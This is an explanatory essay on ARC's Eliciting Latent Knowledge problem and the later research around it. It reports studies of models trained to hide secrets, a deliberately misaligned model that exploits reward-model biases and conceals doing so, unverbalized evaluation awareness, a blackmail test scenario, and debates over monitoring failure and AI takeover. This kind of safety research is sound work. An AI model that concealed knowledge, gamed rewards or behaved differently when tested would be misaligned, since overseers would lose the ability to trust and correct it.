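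The researchers knew which examples were Bob's. On average, their detectors flagged Bob about as well when his faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave the wrong one, which is what ARC wanted from a method based on reasons instead of outputs. But these detectors only flag statistical outliers and don't explain the model's behaviour in ARC's sense. Their failures are therefore evidence against a simpler substitute for ARC's method, which these experiments didn't test.

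### Secrets planted in a model

In 2025 several groups began to study models that conceal a fact they use. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a "Taboo" model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appears in the training data or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from examples of hints.

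They added two more kinds of secret later that year in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). One model obeys coded instructions in its prompt and never reveals them. Another gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller model acted as auditor and guessed the secret with help from different techniques.

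The best techniques required no access to the model's internals. The researchers started the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender. They did much worse on Taboo, whose training strongly suppresses one English word, though asking for the word in another language helped. Tools that read the model's activations also helped, but less than these techniques, partly because a model can refuse a question without computing anything about the secret.

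An earlier draft greatly overstated how well those internal tools worked on Taboo, because the training data consisted almost entirely of the secret task, which left obvious traces in the activations. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation.

Cywiński and colleagues knew every secret in advance, and they acknowledge that someone might discover the secrets just by talking to the models for longer. Their models also differ from ARC's human simulator. The right prompt can bring out a model's secret because its other answers depend on that secret. Starting a human simulator's reply differently won't bring out what the predictor has inferred about the tampering, because the simulator never uses that information in its answers.

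*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models whose developers trained them to suppress sensitive topics, so the researchers didn't have to plant facts for the models to conceal. Techniques meant to encourage honesty recovered more facts than the models' ordinary answers contained, although none used data about those topics. Some of the best seemed to work by impairing the models' ability to hide information. Simple prompts also worked well on much more capable models, which may mean only that the censorship is shallow. The researchers still needed to know the suppressed facts to recognise them in the models' answers.

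The newest test responds to how easy many of these secrets were to extract. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (October 2026) argue that if a few rounds of questioning are enough, success is better evidence that the test model is weak than that the method works. Failure is also uninformative if training has destroyed the knowledge. A useful test model should therefore retain the knowledge, withhold only what its overseer would miss, and keep withholding it under pressure.

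The researchers built such models around the task of finding flaws in computer code. They took the answers from public collections of known flaws and discarded cases where the label looked wrong. The starting model found about 71% of the hard flaws, and the weaker model acting as overseer found about 8%. The strongest version they built resisted questioning and further training much better than most earlier test models, though more training could still partly undo its behaviour.

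The overseer's ignorance is real here, which brings the test closer to ARC's problem. However, Finke and colleagues confirm that the model has the knowledge by finding the flaw described in plain English in its private reasoning. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can make a model disclose something it can already put into words, but not whether a method can translate concepts that people lack, which was the difficulty ARC put first.

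### Models that read another model's activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained something similar to ARC's reporter. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, further trained to take another copy's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training used about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and guesses at the words just before or after it.

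The researchers then gave the oracles activations from the secret-keeping models, which were unlike anything the oracles had been trained on. The oracles named the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On the coded instructions they scored 59% against 52%. So a reporter trained on one kind of question can generalize somewhat to another. Karvonen and colleagues could confirm this because they knew the correct answers.

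An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that text, rather than from other information stored in the model. To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles often guess wrongly, and they were not trained to express doubt.

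*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this kind of reconstruction still makes oracles hard to evaluate, because on many tests it can score as well as a true reading of the activations. An oracle that works this way is much like a human simulator, since it reports what someone could infer from the visible evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trains oracles on activations from models that hide a Taboo word, and describes blind spots for particular concepts.

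Other researchers want to train the model itself to report what it knows. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the first one doesn't. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from ARC's two reporters. It trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, then, when the model is used, asks it for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator is available for training, so the method relies on extrapolation. The model might extrapolate to the truth or only to what a very well-informed person would say, and ARC had shown that these can differ.

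### Explanations that nobody labelled

An oracle learns from questions with known answers. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs none. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, as $R(z)$. Training reduces the average error

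$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big],$$

so a description scores well if it carries enough information to rebuild the activation. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

The method resembles the 2022 contest entries that rewarded a reporter for helping another AI. ARC had objected that such a reporter could hide messages in its wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The second model rebuilt the activations almost as well from the altered descriptions, so there was little sign of hidden messages.

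But many of the descriptions contained false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. The researchers could check such claims against the passages, and they found a substantial error rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

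They also deleted claims one at a time to see how much each contributed. Removing a true claim usually did more damage than removing a false one, but removing a false claim related to the subject did more damage than removing an irrelevant one. This is plausibly because a false claim can still carry useful information, as when naming the wrong king conveys the right dynasty. Training rewards useful text whether or not it is true, which partly supports ARC's objection even if the model uses no secret code.

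Another reason for caution is that, before its main training, the first model learnt to copy summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would attend to in a passage. It therefore began with accounts that another AI found plausible. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They can't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's internal reasoning, because their error rates cover only claims about the passage.

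They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. The model had learned about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, from invented documents about a single made-up research paper. Further training had taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. AI auditors that used the descriptions could work out the underlying cause without seeing any training data, which they couldn't reliably do with earlier tools.

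The researchers already knew the cause, and this influenced which layer they tested. They took activations from a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Descriptions from a later layer never mentioned reward models. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have had to choose a layer without that knowledge.

One success involved a fault whose cause nobody knew beforehand. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the reply, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. The cause was still something people could find and recognise.

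### A belief with no answer key

The same study also tried to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 thinks it is being tested when the model doesn't say so. This matters for safety because models may behave better when they detect a test, but there is no record of what the model "really" believes. Among these experiments, this one is the closest to the case ARC feared.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead varied the conditions and checked whether the measurement changed as expected. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each of the model's responses and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. This flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered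 the share of flagged responses or left it unchanged, and pushing the activations towards or away from "this is a test" moved it in the expected direction.

The measure can still miss a lot. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure detected less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because 50 points were too few for such a long response. The researchers recommend using it to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) instead builds a model specifically to study the question. An activation oracle is then asked whether that model believes it is in a test or in real use, with the two options given in both orders in case the oracle favours the last one.

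Researchers can partly make up for the lack of an answer key by changing the circumstances, but only because they know roughly what makes a situation look like a test. To check a reporter in the same way, the vault's owner would have to know which actions make tampering more likely, and nobody knows that in the case of the memory fault.

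## How much research changed direction, and the case against the change

In early 2022, according to the job notice *ARC is hiring!*, two researchers, Christiano and Xu, were carrying out ARC's turn from amplification to ELK. ARC aimed to hire one or two more, above all people excited about inventing algorithms and counterexamples like those in its ELK report. It offered salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year. In 2026, ARC listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano.

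These numbers are small, but few people anywhere worked on such problems. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay complaining about this, counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, less than 2% of the company's roughly 400 staff. The essay called the ratio at AI companies "a little better" than elsewhere.

More people worked on ELK than ARC employed. Many outsiders entered ARC's contest, and groups at EleutherAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere later ran experiments on the problem. These groups mostly measured how often a technique recovers the truth from an existing model, rather than using ARC's worst-case method.

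ARC also started the evaluation organisation METR, which began as a project called ARC Evals, according to METR's short staff profile *Paul Christiano*. Christiano advised METR and sat on its board, but is no longer affiliated with it. Testing what a model can do and how it behaves is useful whether or not anyone solves ELK.

Research on better supervision continued alongside ELK. In 2026, for example, Elasky and colleagues were still testing debate, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reported a test of a new training protocol.

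The change was nearly complete for Christiano, decisive for ARC and modest for everyone else. Christiano doesn't seem to want the field to shift much further. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding of how machine learning behaves, and that he underrated such work in 2016. He thinks it is also worth spending "a bit of effort" on fundamentally new methods, and he places ARC's work in this category.

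### Two hopes of avoiding the problem

Christiano and colleagues knew in 2021 that many people expected alignment to succeed without a worst-case solution to ELK. They thought these optimists implicitly held one of two beliefs.

One hope is that ELK will turn out to be easy, even for extremely capable systems. A reporter trained on questions people can answer may also answer harder ones honestly, or interpretability may reveal the model's latent knowledge. The case of a predictor with alien concepts would then never come up in practice.

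The other hope is that, although ELK will eventually matter, weaker systems supervised by methods such as debate can help people reach a safer position first.

Christiano and colleagues had not met anyone who thought ELK would be a real problem but was content to leave it unsolved. They imagined AI systems building a factory in Tanzania so complicated that the systems' owners couldn't tell whether it made tiny drones designed to kill everyone. People would have to either trust the factory anyway or keep up a permanent arms race with their own AI.

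The experiments with "quirky" models give the first hope some support, because simple probes trained on easy questions recovered much of the truth on hard ones. The behaviour of the best current models is less encouraging. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* points out that these models often pursue the appearance of success, and takes this as evidence against training giving models goals about the world instead of about what their evaluators observe. In the vault example, a model that pursued appearances would care about the footage instead of the diamond. Christiano similarly thinks that penalising bad behaviour may produce models that try harder to avoid the penalty, and that evidence from the last few years makes this look more likely. But this evidence mostly concerns models trained to complete tasks, and a separate reporter trained only to answer questions might generalise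 better.

The second hope depends on AI systems becoming useful for alignment research before people lose the ability to check their work. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects AI to help a lot, but worries that its conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term. He also expects the period when these methods would be needed to be chaotic, with scarce human attention going to immediate threats. If existing methods failed, a successful effort to slow AI down would probably gain months or years, not decades. He thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

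Christiano and colleagues argued that work on ELK would be useful both to researchers who expect honesty to generalise and to those who rely on breaking tasks into pieces. The first group needs to know which failures to measure and what to try if they appear, while the second needs to know when it is unsafe to train a model directly on the result of one piece without checking how that result was reached. This is a good argument for some research on ELK, but it doesn't establish that ELK should come before improving debate or amplification.

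### Whether a solution would be enough

Pessimists such as Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a different complaint. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares argued that ELK, like most other alignment research, did not address the main difficulty. He expected a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its alignment doesn't.

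Soares presented ELK through an imaginary conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and warned that he might have misunderstood it. In his version, developers train a reporter alongside an AI system. The reporter reveals when the system begins to consider deception, and a third system uses this knowledge to bring out the bad behaviour in training, where gradient descent can correct it. He saw three problems:

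- The new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Most human technology accumulated in culture instead of genes, and an AI system might similarly learn things between training steps that further training can't easily undo.
- The system's concepts might suddenly become unreadable. Someone who scanned mammals' brains throughout evolution might learn to decode the visual cortex, then find those tools nearly useless for a primate that has begun to think about topology.
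- A reporter that did keep up would have to understand an alien mind. It would then be very capable itself, and developers would need some way to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

An ARC researcher replied that ELK was meant to get answers to narrow questions about the consequences of actions, as one ingredient of outer alignment. ARC didn't plan to ask a model whether it was being deceptive, because the model might not know. The researcher said the sharp left turn belonged more to inner alignment. The correction is fair, but it also means that solving ELK might leave Soares's problem unsolved.

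Christiano answered at length and mainly asked for details. He listed four ways a model might gain abilities outside gradient descent: running its own search, having patterns of thought compete inside it, reasoning about how to think better, or deploying new algorithms. He considered some of these real problems but none fatal. He argued that if an aligned model invents a new way of thinking that could go wrong, it will also try to solve that problem, just as people today try to prepare for the AI systems they are about to build.

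To handle unreadable concepts, ARC planned to update the reporter at every step of gradient descent, so that each update would start from a working reporter and only have to account for a small change. Christiano wanted to know what the model might be computing that would make this fail. ARC had described such a case when it judged the contest entries earlier that year, in which a predictor develops a second way of modelling the world. This case makes Soares's second objection concrete, and it requires no abilities from outside gradient descent.

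Another commenter objected that working only on problems one can state concretely assumes that stating them isn't the hard part. Christiano replied that "concrete" didn't mean "formalised". He said he would have taken the sharp left turn more seriously as an obstacle if it had emerged from many failed proposals, but that existing proposals failed for much more basic reasons. The commenter largely accepted this. Richard Ngo, whose views Soares had also discussed, thought Soares's picture had perhaps a 20% chance of being right.

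By 2026 Christiano thought a takeover might not need such a turn. He wrote that a model that tries to take over the US government doesn't have to differ in any conceptually surprising way from one that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to earn a reward; it only has to be more capable.

### A planner and its supervisor

On 11 December 2022, Christiano discussed many of the same issues with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour was pessimistic because companies were racing, time was short, and researchers got little useful feedback on questions as abstract as alignment. Christiano expected 5–50% of investment in AI to go to alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1–5%.

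Christiano described a simple plan resembling the second hope. Developers evaluate a random sample of an AI planner's decisions with help from AI supervisors. If this works well enough, any action the planner knows people would dislike on reflection will predictably score low, so training should favour a planner that tries to take good actions. He named two main ways the plan could fail: the evaluations might not be good enough, or the planner might behave well only until it had a chance to pursue its own goals.

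Alfour tested the plan with an example. Suppose the supervisors can judge plans up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something that causes damage much later. The supervisors see nothing wrong and approve it.

Christiano asked how the planner could gain this ability without the supervisors gaining it too. In his design, both are outputs of one model and receive the same data, so whatever improves one may improve the other. He said his own research, on ELK, concerned the case where this fails because the planner implicitly understands something about a plan's consequences but the supervisor doesn't use that knowledge in its answers. Christiano therefore saw ELK as part of making assisted supervision work, not an alternative to it. Someone who wants to skip ELK has to either expect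 the supervisor to use the shared knowledge anyway or use only planners too weak for the gap to matter.

Alfour also worried about models that think with the help of tools, notes and other models. Christiano suspected that this only postponed the question, since people would also judge a planner's decisions to build or join such systems. But he agreed in principle that a model with just a pencil and paper could end up deliberately disempowering everyone without representing that fact internally. A reporter that reads only the model's internal computation could not detect it. This is a more definite limit on ELK than the sharp left turn.

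### How the forecasts of 2021 turned out

In ARC's report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. His co-authors held different views. The optimism came from progress on finding any training loss that favoured the direct translator, which had at first seemed to be the core of the problem. By the time they published, Christiano and his colleagues thought several of their penalties could handle the simplest version of the counterexample. They no longer saw a clear fundamental obstacle and expected rapid incremental progress.

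| Forecast in December 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 50% that worst-case ELK is solvable | still open in 2026, with no solution and no general proof that one is impossible |
| 25% for major progress within a year | ARC changed its approach in November 2022 but did not solve the original difficulty |
| optimism about either significant progress or a clear reason for the difficulty by the end of 2022 | a new research programme, but no clear reason for the difficulty |

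Friedl and colleagues' 2026 proof doesn't settle the first forecast, because it covers only training on feedback about behaviour. The second is harder to score. ARC's move to explaining models certainly changed how it saw the problem, so someone who expects that approach to work could count it as major progress. But by 2026 ARC had mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, the part closest to ELK. Even if the forecast failed, it gave only a 25% chance, so one miss is weak evidence about Christiano's judgement. The more general optimism about 2022 fared worse, because ARC had clearly achieved neither of the two kinds of success that would have borne it out.

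### How long existing methods might last

Five years after the report, Christiano put a number on the chance that the field will need something new. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He sorts most current research into three groups and explains how each could fail:

- Researchers try to understand how training shapes a model's behaviour, so that they can adjust it. All of this work could fail together if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details.
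- Others monitor models or change the training incentives, so that attempts to take over fail or don't pay. Even optimists expect this to stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour when an untrusted adviser points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen.
- A third group looks for signs of misalignment. If they find some, developers may have no good response except to slow down or put more effort into the other two kinds of work.

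He considers ambitious interpretability research the largest exception. It aims for tools strong enough to train against, and he thinks it is quite similar to ARC's work. The second group faces much the same difficulty as the amplified overseer did, because its success depends on what people can recognise with help.

The estimate isn't a forecast of takeover. Christiano's probability for that was similar, but he called this somewhat coincidental. Developers could find a new method after the old ones fail, or use adequate methods badly. Some invented figures show how the numbers can match. Suppose existing methods break down in 25% of possible futures, and AI takes over in 40% of those and in 20% of the rest. The total risk is

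$$0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25.$$

In this example, 60% of takeovers happen in futures where existing methods could have worked. Christiano acknowledges this possibility as one of the main arguments against a project like ARC, since a technical researcher might prevent more harm by improving the use of existing methods.

Christiano's public statements became more urgent later in the year. In September, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Constantin (2026) reported the 10% estimate in November in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Both statements concern takeover, so they don't directly revise the estimate for existing methods.

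A commenter under *Returning to ARC* challenged the estimate from the opposite direction. Christiano had written that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, so the commenter asked how there could be a 70–80% chance that current methods keep working up to superhuman AI when they don't align even today's models.

Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers can no longer use the methods to get competitive work from an AI system "without having it take over". He thought a few lines of defence remained between existing systems and a serious risk of takeover, though he didn't know how long they would last. He also thought developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. This definition removes the contradiction, but it sets a low standard for success. The methods would still count as working if a model regularly cheated on its tasks, as long as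 it did useful work and never seized control.

The commenter accepted the clarification but doubted that there were many techniques to push. The commenter thought most alignment work was ordinary reinforcement learning in environments loosely associated with good behaviour. Recent security incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates across companies' models, even though the companies invested very different amounts in alignment. Developers also supervised their models so poorly that weeks could pass before they noticed a model hacking other companies.

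Christiano said he did count adjusting those environments as an existing method, along with simple monitoring of models in use. He gave such changes a higher chance of helping than the commenter did, but didn't think the difference was worth arguing about there. The commenter still thought the case for aligning superintelligence this way was very weak, but didn't rule it out.
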